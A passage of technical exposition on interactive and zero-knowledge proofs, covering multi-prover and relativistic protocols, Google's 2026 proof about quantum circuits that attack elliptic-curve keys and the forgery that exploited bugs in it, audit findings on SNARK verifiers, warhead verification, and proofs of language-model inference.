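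László Babai, Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in the early 1990s that the problems with two-prover proofs are exactly those in NEXP, a theorem known as MIP = NEXP. Witnesses for problems in NEXP may be exponentially long. For example, a short program can describe a graph with 2³⁰⁰ vertices by deciding whether any two given vertices are joined. No computer could write down a colouring of this graph, but each vertex's name has only 300 bits, so Bob can ask about any vertex.

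If Bob checked only random edges, he would probably miss a single fault in such a graph. Instead, he asks about the multilinear extension of the colouring and runs the sum-check protocol with Alice to test all the edges together. At the end he needs the extension's value at a random point, which he gets from Carol, who hasn't seen the conversation. He asks further questions to test whether the answers come from a multilinear polynomial. With one prover, he could check only problems solvable with polynomial memory, which researchers believe to be a much smaller class than the one he can check with two.

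### Provers who share entangled particles

Quantum mechanics lets Alice and Carol coordinate better without sending messages. Before the test, they can prepare pairs of entangled photons and each take one photon from every pair. If they measure a pair with polarising filters at angles that differ by θ, their results agree with probability cos²θ. Each result on its own is random, with both outcomes equally likely, so neither prover can use it to send a signal.

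On the ring of five, the provers number the vertices in order, and each sets the filter to 72° times the number of the vertex received. If Bob sends both the same vertex, their answers always agree. Every pair of neighbours is 72° apart because five steps make a full circle, so the provers' answers for neighbours differ with probability 1 − cos²72°, about 90.5%. They pass 95.2% of rounds instead of 90%. Their errors are spread evenly over the five edges instead of falling on one, and no fixed colouring describes their answers.

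Entanglement between the provers threatens soundness, because a proof that covers only provers with fixed tables doesn't apply to entangled ones. *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Ma, Kon and colleagues, 2025) cites examples of games in which entangled provers always convince a verifier that a graph needs fewer colours than it does.

Entanglement also helps honest provers, and the verifier can use it to set harder tests. MIP\* is the class of problems with proofs by several entangled provers, and Ji and colleagues proved that it equals RE. A problem is in RE if a computer can eventually confirm every true statement, though it may search forever on a false one. The best-known example is whether a given program ever stops. Their proof converts any program into a two-prover game. If the program stops, entangled provers can win with probability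 as close to 1 as they like. If it runs forever, they win at most half the time. The verifier's work depends on the program's length, not its running time.

The proof repeatedly compresses long games into short ones. To avoid sending long questions, Bob makes the provers generate their own by measuring their entangled particles, and he tests whether they did so honestly. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so none can even estimate for every game how often entangled provers can win. The result also refuted Connes' embedding conjecture, open in pure mathematics since 1976.

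Perfect zero knowledge is also possible when the provers share entanglement. *Spatial Isolation Implies Zero Knowledge Even in a Quantum World* proved this for all of NEXP, with two provers and many rounds. *Perfect zero knowledge for quantum multiprover interactive proofs* (2019) extended it to all of MIP\* in one round, but its protocol needed six provers because it splits the information among them. *Two prover perfect zero knowledge for MIP\** (2024) reduced the number to two, and *Succinct Perfect Zero-knowledge for MIP\** (2025) shortened the messages. In principle, then, two provers could convince Bob that a program stops without telling him anything about when, but the honest provers in these theorems have unlimited computing power.

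### Separating provers by the speed of light

Provers in locked rooms might still find a way to communicate, but no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a verifier stands next to each prover, both verifiers ask their questions at the same moment, and both get their answers before light could travel from one prover to the other, neither answer can depend on the other question. Adrian Kent used this limit to build a commitment in 1999.

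Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues carried out the first such proof of three-colourability in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020), published in *Nature* in 2021. They simplified a protocol from *Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* (Crépeau, Massenet and colleagues, 2019), in which each prover answers with two numbers from 0 to 2. In every round, the provers start from a colouring whose colours are randomly numbered 0 to 2, and split each vertex's colour into two random labels that add up to it modulo 3. Each verifier sends its prover an edge and a bit, and the prover returns the label that the bit selects for each end of the edge.

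Suppose an edge has the colours 2 and 0, with the labels 1 and 1 at one end and 2 and 1 at the other. The verifiers run one of two tests:

- In a fifth of the rounds, they send the same edge and opposite bits. One prover returns 1 and 2, and the other returns 1 and 1. The sums are 2 and 0, so the two ends have different colours.
- In the other rounds, they send the same bit with edges that share a vertex, and check that both provers give the same label for it. Without this test, the provers could ignore the edge and always return numbers whose sums differ.

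The verifiers can learn a colour only by asking both provers about the same vertex, so they see at most a random pair of different colours, as in the one-prover protocol.

The graph had 588 vertices and 1,097 edges. About half a million rounds reduced the soundness error to e⁻¹⁰⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In one version, the pairs stood 60 metres apart, which light crosses in 200 nanoseconds, and every exchange took at most 192 nanoseconds. In another, they stood 390 metres apart, and exchanges took 840 of the available 1,300 nanoseconds. The whole proof took about one second at the short distance and two at the long one. The provers' circuit boards couldn't store 588 random labels for every round, so they used an error-correcting code to compute the labels from 13 random numbers per round. Any four labels computed this way are independent, which is enough because each round reveals only four.

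Alikhani and colleagues calculated the figure of 192 nanoseconds by taking their longest measured time, 280 nanoseconds, subtracting 112 for delays inside the verifiers' own electronics, and adding 24 for timing errors. Without the subtraction, the verifiers would have had to be about 91 metres apart.

In 2025 Ma and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, ran 600,000 rounds of questioning between two places 40 metres apart in a Singapore office building. Their equipment needed a separation of only 30 metres. Asking the questions took 0.037 seconds and the whole process took 1.4 seconds, much of it spent handling network packets. In their design for a bank, each customer's identity is a public three-colourable graph. The customer's card holds the colouring and acts as one prover, and the bank's computer acts as the other.

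Neither experiment has a proof of soundness against entangled provers. Alikhani and colleagues thought their protocol was probably secure against them but couldn't prove it. Adding a third prover, who must repeat the answers of one of the others, makes soundness provable, because two particles that are strongly entangled with each other can't be equally entangled with a third. But the proof requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds. Ma and colleagues cite a better analysis that lowers this to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ rounds, which would still take their equipment more than 1,600 years. They argue that this matters little for now, since a stolen bank card can't store entangled particles for long.

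Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, claim to have solved the problem. One prover commits to all the colours, using the commitment above with a large finite field in place of the numbers 0 to 2, and the other opens the two ends of an edge. They ran 220,000 rounds in 0.22 seconds over 300 metres, using a graph with as many vertices and edges as the one Alikhani and colleagues used, and aimed for the same error.

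Their proof assumes that cheating provers begin each round with a fixed colouring, which must have a faulty edge, and bounds the chance that they can change a colour when the verifier asks about that edge. They acknowledge that entangled provers might not follow any fixed colouring, but reply that witnesses for NP statements are ordinary strings by definition. This reply is weak because the definition restricts what counts as a witness, not what a cheating prover may do, and the photon strategy for the ring follows no colouring. Until someone closes this gap, 220,000 rounds are known to be enough only against entangled provers who start each round with a fixed colouring.

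### One prover who plays both parts

Cryptography can also keep two answers apart inside a single machine. *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game* (2022) does this with homomorphic encryption. A non-local game is a test for separated players, like the one on the ring. *A Computational Tsirelson's Theorem for the Value of Compiled XOR Games* (2024) sets out the single-prover version, called a compiled game, in five steps:

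1. Bob picks two questions, say the vertices 3 and 4. He encrypts 3 and sends it.
2. The prover computes its answer under the encryption and returns the encrypted result, which it can't read.
3. Bob sends 4 unencrypted.
4. The prover answers in the clear.
5. Bob decrypts the earlier answer and compares the two.

The prover answers the encrypted question before it sees the second question, and it still can't read the encrypted one when it answers the second.

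For an ordinary computer, this is as good as separation. To prove it, we rewind the prover to step 3 and record its answer to every possible unencrypted question. The resulting table can't noticeably depend on the encrypted question, since otherwise the prover could be used to break the encryption. So a classical prover passes the ring test at most 90% of the time, plus a negligible amount. An honest quantum computer can reach 95.2%, so Bob can use the game to check that a single remote machine is using quantum effects.

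This argument fails for a cheating quantum prover, because measuring one answer disturbs the quantum state that would have produced the others. In 2024, *A Computational Tsirelson's Theorem* and *Quantum bounds for compiled XOR games and d-outcome CHSH games* settled the question for XOR games, such as the ring test, in which all that counts about the two answers is whether they match. *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024) covered every two-player game, but only in the limit as the encryption's security parameter goes to infinity, so it doesn't show how long Bob's key must be. *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games* (2025) began to fill this gap for two players. *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) studied games with more players, and *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite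 compiled nonlocal games* (2025) then gave quantitative bounds for them.

Compiling a game gives up the main advantage of two provers, because security again depends on a hardness assumption, usually learning with errors. Bob must also keep his decryption key secret, so the protocol isn't public-coin and the Fiat-Shamir transform can't make it non-interactive. The number of rounds grows with the number of players.

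### When the provers can signal

The definition allows the provers to share any plan, so two copies of one trained AI model would qualify as long as they couldn't exchange messages during the questioning. But in Alikhani and colleagues' protocol, communicating just one bit per round is enough to ruin the proof. A prover that learns which bit the other received knows which test the verifiers are running. In the colour test it picks labels that make the sums differ, and in the consistency test it returns the labels the provers agreed on. The provers then pass every round on any graph.

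A small total leak does less harm. If separated provers can cheat with probability at most ε, provers who exchange t bits during the whole proof can cheat with probability at most 2ᵗε, because separated provers could guess those bits in advance and be right with probability 2⁻ᵗ. An error of e⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 2⁻¹⁴⁴, so a leak of 100 bits raises it to at most about 2⁻⁴⁴. A channel that carries one bit per round leaks half a million bits, which makes the bound useless.

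Ben-Or and colleagues relied on the cash machine to isolate the two cards. Ma and colleagues used a single verifier and three provers at the ends of 30-metre fibres, so they had to trust that nobody could intercept the questions. Verifiers who stand next to the provers avoid this problem, but they have to know their own positions and keep their clocks synchronised. Most of the experiments took the time from satellites, whose signals an attacker can forge. Weng and colleagues criticise the earlier experiment for compensating for delays, which a prover might exploit, and did not do so themselves. Allowing for clock errors, their slowest exchange took 940 of the available 1,000 nanoseconds, so a further clock error of 60 nanoseconds would have left enough time for a signal.

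## What a valid proof establishes: Google's hidden quantum circuit

A proof system guarantees a mathematical statement, but people who rely on a proof usually want to know something about the world. In March 2026, Google Quantum AI published a proof whose mathematical statement differed from what people wanted to know. With co-authors from Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, the group claimed to have found a way for a quantum computer to use far fewer resources to break the elliptic-curve keys that protect Bitcoin and Ethereum. It kept the method secret and offered a zero-knowledge proof that it had one.

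These keys work like Alice's in Schnorr's protocol. The secret is an exponent, and the group consists of about 2²⁵⁶ points on a curve called secp256k1. Shor's algorithm can find the exponent, but only on a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. The resources it needs depend mainly on the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made of hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and these gates take up most of the running time.

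Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, claim to have two circuits for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million, with roughly twice as many qubits.

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, explain why they published a proof instead of the circuits. The circuits would give attackers a roadmap, but if Google said nothing, owners of vulnerable systems might think they had more time than they do. Publishing figures without evidence could also do harm, because the value of a cryptocurrency depends partly on public confidence.

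### Testing a circuit that nobody may see

Google made its proof with SP1, a zkVM. The designers of a zkVM write equations for a simple processor once, instead of turning each program into its own list of equations. A developer then writes an ordinary program, and a compiler translates it into the processor's instructions. The prover runs the program and records the processor's state after every instruction. Each state follows from the previous one by fixed rules, so a succinct argument can show that the whole record is correct.

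Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives a toy example, a program that reads two secret 32-bit numbers and outputs their sum. A proof with the output 5 shows that the prover ran the program on two numbers that add up to 5. The numbers could be 2 and 3, 1 and 4, or, because 32-bit sums wrap around, 6 and 4,294,967,295.

Google's program takes a quantum circuit as its secret input and does the following:

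1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the circuit and outputs it. This commits Google to one particular circuit.
2. It feeds the circuit into another hash function, which generates 9,024 pairs of points to add.
3. It runs the circuit on each pair, checks the answer, and counts the qubits and gates.
4. It stops with an error if any answer is wrong or any count is over its limit. Otherwise it outputs the limits.

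Ordinary computers usually can't simulate a quantum circuit of this size. Google's circuits are an exception because they do classical arithmetic with reversible gates, plus some measurements that clear temporary qubits. Shor's algorithm runs this arithmetic on a superposition of many inputs, but the program can test it on one input at a time.

SP1 then split the record of billions of instructions into pieces of about four million. It made a hash-based proof for each piece and combined these into one by proving that it had checked them. SP1's hash-based proofs are succinct but not zero-knowledge, so it wrapped the result in a Groth16 proof, which hides the circuit. Groth16 depends on elliptic curves too, and Babbush and colleagues note the irony that a large quantum computer could forge their proof.

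The test inputs come from a hash of the circuit, as in the Fiat-Shamir transform, so Google couldn't pick inputs that a bad circuit happens to get right. A circuit that fails on more than 1% of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰, so changing it slightly and retrying until it passes is hopeless. The tests give much less assurance about rarer errors. A circuit that fails on 0.1% of inputs passes about once in 8,300 tries, and a dishonest prover could easily make that many.

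To check the proof, the verifier needs the public outputs and a verification key, which identifies the compiled program. A valid proof shows that the prover has some input on which this exact program finishes and produces these outputs. The proof shows the input to be an efficient quantum circuit only if the program accepts nothing else.

### From one addition to a stolen key

The program tests only the addition of two points, which is the most resource-intensive part of the attack. It outputs limits of 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other. Babbush and colleagues derive the resources needed for the whole attack with a short calculation.

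Shor's algorithm here uses two 256-bit exponents. Processing them 16 bits at a time takes 32 additions, each of which adds a point from a precomputed table of 2¹⁶ entries. A direct table lookup replaces the first addition, and extra work on an ordinary computer replaces the last three, leaving 28. Each remaining addition needs three table lookups, which take 3 × 65,536 = 196,608 Toffoli gates. With the lookups included, each addition in the first circuit takes 2,896,608 gates, so all 28 take about 81 million. Holding the table index takes 16 more qubits, for a total of 1,191. The second circuit needs about 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits.

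The proof doesn't cover this step, though few experts would doubt it because it relies on techniques that other researchers have used for years. *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, by the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software, points out that the proof would not catch an error elsewhere in the attack. It also objects that Google's paper doesn't explain how errors in the additions build up. If the errors simply add, 28 additions that each fail on 1% of inputs would spoil at most 28% of attempts, and the attacker could try again.

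The figures for time and hardware are much less certain. Babbush and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough if each operation fails once in a thousand times and each qubit connects to four neighbours. Engineers have reached such error rates only on small devices. If the control electronics react within 10 microseconds, the attack would take 18 or 23 minutes. Half of the work doesn't depend on the victim's key, so a machine that has done it in advance could find a key in about 9 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might have time to redirect one.

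### A proof of zero gates

About two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits, no Toffoli gates and 8.3 million total operations, under Google's limit of 17 million. The proof passed Google's verification software with the same verification key. Keegan Ryan made it by exploiting two bugs he had found in Google's program, not by finding a better quantum algorithm.

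The first concerns how the program reads the secret circuit. Each operation has a number from 0 to 17 that gives its type. Computation is slow inside a zkVM, so Google's programmers had turned off the check that the number is in this range. The compiled program looks up the type in two tables, first to find the code that adds the operation to the right counter, then to find the code that carries it out. Ryan chose a type number so large that the first lookup ran past the end of its table and into the second. The program then carried out the Toffoli gate without counting it.

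The second bug made the circuit easier to build. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so a circuit can't erase a temporary value and must undo the computation that produced it. A Toffoli gate replaces its target qubit c with c XOR (a AND b), where a and b are the other two qubits. Google's program didn't check that the three qubits were different. If all of them are the same qubit, the result is c XOR c, which is always 0. Ryan could therefore erase any qubit and build ordinary, irreversible logic.

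His first complete circuit used 1,288 qubits, which beat one of Google's circuits but was 113 over the limit of the other. Division modulo a 256-bit prime took up most of the qubits. Some numbers shrink during the division while others grow, so he let them share space, which reduced the total to 1,164 qubits. The circuit actually uses 5,980,691 Toffoli gates.

Ryan's proof is a valid proof of a true statement, that Google's program accepts a certain input, so he broke no cryptography. Google's description of the program is false. Ryan could also have reported any plausible number of gates instead of zero, and nobody could have told his proof from one based on a real discovery.

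In early April, before the forgery, Simon (2026) asked on a post-quantum cryptography mailing list, in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, whether anyone had independently reviewed Google's result. Marin Ivezic replied that the proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim. The forgery shows a weakness in that argument. A reviewer who could see Ryan's circuit would have rejected it, because a quantum computer can't run a Toffoli gate on three copies of the same qubit.

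Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues published a revised paper on 15 April with a note that it fixes the bug. The revised paper has a new verification key, so proofs made for the old program no longer count. The circuit hashes are also new, because the program now hashes the circuit files directly. Babbush and colleagues say the circuits are the same, but outsiders can't confirm this from the hashes. The bugs had made Google's first proof worthless as evidence, but they gave no reason to think the circuits didn't exist. The new proof is evidence that they do, as long as the corrected program has no further bugs of this kind.

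### Two months of secrecy

Schrottenloher (2026) soon provided better evidence in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which gives complete circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He took the main idea from an earlier Google paper on a different quantum algorithm.

One division and one multiplication modulo a prime take up most of the computation in adding two points. To multiply 5 by 3 modulo 23, the circuit first runs a version of Euclid's algorithm on 23 and 3. If the second number is even, the circuit halves it. If it is odd, the circuit subtracts the smaller number from the larger, halves the difference and puts the smaller number first. The successive pairs are (23, 3), (3, 10), (3, 5), (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). The circuit records only which kind of step it took each time.

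Undoing the recorded steps from (1, 0) would lead back to (23, 3). The circuit works modulo 23 and starts from (5, 0) instead, which multiplies every number by 5. The pairs are (5, 5), (15, 5), (15, 2), (15, 4) and (0, 15), where 15 is the product of 3 and 5. Finally, the circuit runs Euclid's algorithm backwards to turn the record into 3 again. Running the whole multiplication in reverse performs a division. Older circuits divided by computing an inverse and then multiplying by it, which took more gates and memory.

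In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), the co-author who had found Google's method, congratulated Schrottenloher and wrote that the key ideas were the same. The method had stayed secret for two months. Gidney and his colleagues had known that anyone could work it out from their earlier papers, and had not expected the secret to last the year.

Gidney now argues against publishing research this way, for three reasons:

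- Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, so the number of people working on a question can easily grow a hundredfold.
- Knowing that a solution exists can be enough to find it. George Dantzig, as a student, solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.
- A proof shows criminals and governments whom to threaten for the secret.

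*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first reason. It describes a public contest in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents improved a circuit for point addition. Gidney calls the contest a direct consequence of Google's paper. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was about 1.5 billion, half that of Google's low-gate circuit. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both papers.

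| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2,700,000 | zero-knowledge proof |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2,100,000 | zero-knowledge proof |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | about 2,390,000 | public code |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | about 1,860,000 | public code |
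| Long and colleagues, best score in July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | public code |
| Long and colleagues, adapted to the full attack | 1,162 | 1,684,161 | public code |

The contest's task was easier than the full attack because an ordinary computer supplied one of the two points. In the full attack, a quantum register selects that point from the table. The last row accounts for this difference, but Long and colleagues caution that their counting conventions differ from Google's.

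The case for secrecy depends on how long the circuits stay secret. Gidney thinks a quantum computer able to break these keys is unlikely within a few years, but he puts the chance above 10%, and some companies, especially hardware makers, could not replace their cryptography in time. Withholding the circuits for several years might have helped these companies, but two months of secrecy made almost no difference. Jeffrey Burdges had predicted this in the mailing-list discussion, arguing that a well-funded attacker can always hire people to reproduce such a result. Trail of Bits adds that secrecy slows other researchers, who can't build on a circuit they can't see. Gidney concludes that the benefits are negligible and that researchers should publish openly.

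### Missing constraints

Google's program used a wrong definition of a quantum circuit. Developers who write equations by hand instead of using a zkVM make a similar mistake when they leave out a constraint, which makes the arithmetic circuit under-constrained. An example is the missing equation that let Alice "prove" that her program returned 63.

Part of the cause is that a developer has to write both a procedure that computes the values and the constraints that the verifier checks, and the constraints may allow values that the procedure would never produce. For example, computing a square root takes many constraints, so the developer may let the prover supply the root and constrain only its square. In the field of 101 elements, 6 and 95 both have the square 36. If the program then doubles the root, an honest prover gets 12, but a cheating one can use 95 and prove that the answer is 89.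 The developer needs another constraint that excludes the larger root.

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects between 2018 and 2024. They found that developers struggle most to write correct arithmetic circuits, and they blame low-level tools that lack basic features such as data types. Circuits can also be over-constrained, which means they reject valid witnesses and can lock honest users out of a system. *zkFuzz* (2025) describes a subtler case, in which the program that computes the values would crash on an input but the constraints still accept it.

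Application developers who use a zkVM don't write constraints, but the zkVM's designers do, and an error in those constraints affects every program that runs on it. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, tested six zkVMs, including SP1, which Google used. Their automated tool combines programs that should give the same result into one program with a known output, and injects faults to see whether the zkVM still accepts the run. They found eleven bugs in three of the systems. One was in RISC Zero, which auditors had already examined, and earned them a $50,000 reward. LambdaClass, in *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM*, had described two bugs in an earlier version of SP1 that together allowed false proofs, and blamed complicated code and commercial pressure to release it early.

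### A verifier that trusted the prover's numbers

Even if the constraints are right, the verifier may fail to check them. In February 2026, Sheoran and Wik, researchers at OtterSec, found such a flaw in Dusk Network, a blockchain for private payments whose currency was worth about $60 million. They describe it in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*.

PLONK uses one equation for every gate, with coefficients called selectors that switch its parts on and off. Setting one selector to 1 makes the gate a multiplication, and setting another adds an input to the sum. The selectors define the circuit, so they are public, and the verifier holds commitments to them. In Dusk's version, the prover sends the values of four selector polynomials at the random challenge point, and the verifier used them in its final equation without checking them against the commitments.

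A forger could therefore make up a proof, compute the challenge, set three of the selectors to 0 and solve the final equation for the fourth, much as with a weak Fiat-Shamir transform. On a test network, the researchers created 2,000 units of the currency from nothing and sent 1,337 of them to another user in an ordinary transaction. Because the payments are private, the forged money would have been difficult to find afterwards.

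Dusk committed a correction the day after the report and released it publicly two weeks later. Several audits, including one of the PLONK code in December 2023, had missed the flaw. Sheoran and Wik suspect that the reviewers thought of the selectors as public data and didn't notice that the prover was supplying them. They recommend listing every number in the verifier's final equation and confirming that the verifier either computed it or checked it against a commitment. Jellyfish, a PLONK library by Espresso Systems, had a similar flaw because it left nine of fifteen values out of the hash that determines a challenge. zkSecurity's *Breaking Jolt's Verifier with an Unbound Uni-Skip Claim* reports a related bug in the zkVM Jolt, whose verifier accepted a claimed value of a polynomial without computing the value itself.

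### Proofs about software exploits

Google's paper follows an older proposal to use zero-knowledge proofs to report security holes in software. In that proposal, the witness is an input that makes a program do something it shouldn't, such as give an attacker control. A researcher could convince the program's maker that the flaw is real before revealing it. According to Babbush and colleagues, earlier work mostly demonstrated the idea on flaws that were already public.

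The statement in such a proof has to define the program, the processor it runs on and what counts as an attack. If the processor model is wrong, an exploit that works in the proof may fail on a real machine. A correct proof also doesn't help the program's maker find the flaw. Trail of Bits notes that the usual practice is to publish the technical details about 30 days after a fix becomes available, because defenders need them, and a proof can't replace that step.

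### Comparing warheads

Under a disarmament treaty, an inspector may need to confirm that the objects a country wants to dismantle are real warheads, but the country won't reveal their design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge protocol for physical objects to solve this problem, in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*.

The inspector shines neutrons through an object onto a set of detectors. The number that reach each detector depends on the material in the way, so the raw counts would reveal the design. The country therefore secretly preloads each detector with a fixed total minus the count a real warhead would give. If a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through at one place and 700 at another, the preloads are 700 and 300, and both detectors end at 1,000. A fake that lets 500 through at both places gives 1,200 and 800.

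The country could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the country has to prepare several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on each object. One of the objects is a reference that the inspector already believes to be a warhead. If the country prepares one of two sets for a fake, the inspector puts that set on the reference half the time and sees a pattern. Repeating the test makes cheating riskier, as in the three-colouring protocol. Neutron counts also fluctuate at random, so the country has to randomise the preloads so that the totals fluctuate in the same way whatever the design.

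The protocol shows only that the objects match the reference. The inspector needs another reason to believe that the reference is a warhead, such as having picked it at random from missiles on active duty. If the country had put fakes on those missiles too, every object would pass.

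## Zero-knowledge proofs about machine-learning models

Like the country with the warheads, a company that sells access to an AI model wants outsiders to believe claims about an object it won't let them inspect. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a score for every possible next token. The scores depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the company sets by training the model and often keeps secret. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money that customers can hardly notice. The provider could send some requests to a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, skip layers, or return an old answer to a similar question.

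If the company publishes a commitment to its weights, it can try to prove several things about them:

- Inference: the committed model gives this reply to this prompt.
- Evaluation: the committed model gets this score on this test.
- Training: the committed weights are the result of running a stated procedure on a committed set of data.

These are all NP statements, and the weights are part of the witness. The difficulty is the size of the computation.

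### One layer of a model

A language model consists of many similar layers, and most of the arithmetic in each layer is matrix multiplication. Suppose one layer receives two tokens, each represented by two numbers, and has four weights. A proof for this layer goes as follows:

1. The provider rounds the weights to integers. If the weights are 0.52 and −0.24 in the first row and 0.26 and 0.77 in the second, it multiplies them by 4 and gets 2, −1, 1 and 3. It commits to the multilinear extension of these four numbers.
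2. The input rows are (3, 1) and (2, 4), and the product has the rows (7, 0) and (8, 10). To check it, the verifier picks a random point, say (5, 7). The product's extension is 278 there, which is 76 in the field of 101 elements.
3. This value is a sum of two terms, one for each column of the input, so the prover can prove it by sum-check. It sends 6K² − 6K + 38, whose values at 0 and 1 are both 38 and add up to 76. For the challenge 3, the polynomial gives 74.
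4. The prover opens the weight commitment at (3, 7), which gives 83, and claims that the input's extension is 52 at (5, 3). The verifier checks that 52 × 83 leaves 74.

As in GKR, the protocol then reduces the claim about the input, layer by layer, to a claim about the prompt, which the verifier knows. If the provider had changed the 10 to a 9, it would have had to prove that the value at (5, 7) was 41 instead of 76.

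The saving is large for real matrices. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, processes a text of 4,096 tokens, one matrix product in each of its 64 layers takes about 580 billion multiplications. The three matrices in that product hold fewer than 300 million numbers in total, and the sum-check prover's extra work grows with that total.

Other steps, such as rounding, are harder to write as polynomials. Because the weights were multiplied by 4, the provider has to divide the products by 4 and round them, which gives 2, 0, 2 and 3. It commits to these results and to the remainders, which include −1 for 7 = 4 × 2 − 1 and −2 for 10 = 4 × 3 − 2. The rounding is correct if every remainder is in the table −2, −1, 0, 1. A cheater who rounded 10 to 2 would need the remainder 2, which isn't in the table.

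Models also apply nonlinear functions between the matrix products, such as SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps very negative ones close to zero. The proof system's designers publish a table of every possible rounded input and its output, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the table.

A method called LogUp checks all the lookups together. The prover commits to the number of times m(v) that it used each table entry v. The verifier then picks a random Z and checks that

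Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v),

where the aᵢ are the looked-up values. For the remainders −1, 0, 0 and −2, both sides are 1/(Z+1) + 2/Z + 1/(Z+2). A forged remainder of 2 would add 1/(Z − 2) to the left side, and no entry on the right could match it.

Small fields make proofs faster, but numbers in them wrap around sooner, so designers need tight limits on every sum. They also have to limit the number of lookups, because in the field of 101 elements, for example, 101 copies of the forged remainder would add 101/(Z − 2), which is zero. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses a field of about 2³¹ elements and therefore splits its lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰.

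### What a proof costs

Most of the prover's work is committing to intermediate values, looking them up and checking the equations between them. For a 4,096-token text, Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers, including 34 billion weights, and makes 108 billion lookups.

Proving takes longer per token for long texts because of attention, the step in which the model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Each score needs its own lookup and committed value, and the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Sable takes 1.57 times as long for one text of 16,384 tokens as for four texts of 4,096.

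Early systems handled much smaller problems. zkCNN (2021) covered image classifiers, and zkLLM (2024) proved runs of language models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights) in under 15 minutes. In early 2025, *TopLoc* estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days, or nearly 17 minutes per token. Sable instead proves a single pass over the prompt and the finished reply. That pass gives the scores at every position, so the tokens don't need to be proved one by one.

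In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, cut the proving time for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. The table shows newer systems that handle models hundreds of times larger. The slowdown figure for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, comes from Song, and the other numbers come from Solberg.

| System and model | Parameters | Tokens | Prover time, one GPU | Proof size | Verifier time, one CPU core | Slowdown |
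|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s, RTX PRO 6000 | 135 MiB | 19 s | 50× |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 398 s, RTX PRO 6000 | 346 MiB | 40 s | 41× |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion, 3.3 billion used per token | 4,096 | 85 s, RTX PRO 6000 | 106 MiB | 20 s | 17× |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, 16.2 billion used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 s, H100 | 19 MB per request | – | 71–93× |

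The slowdowns have different baselines. Solberg compares Sable with his own software for running the same integer model. The factor is about 90 instead of 50 when the baseline is standard software running an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B. The 17× in the third row is low partly because his software writes replies slowly with that model. The factor is 41 compared with the time to read the prompt alone. Song's figure for FlashProve also counts only the time to read the prompt.

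The 92-second proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. Solberg measured his own system, but he published the code, so others can repeat the tests.

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the highest-scoring token after the given text, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the rule for when it ends. Without that rule, a provider could cut a reply short and still have a valid proof. Models often choose tokens at random in proportion to their scores. To keep the provider from picking random numbers that suit it, Sable derives them from a hash that includes a number chosen by the customer.

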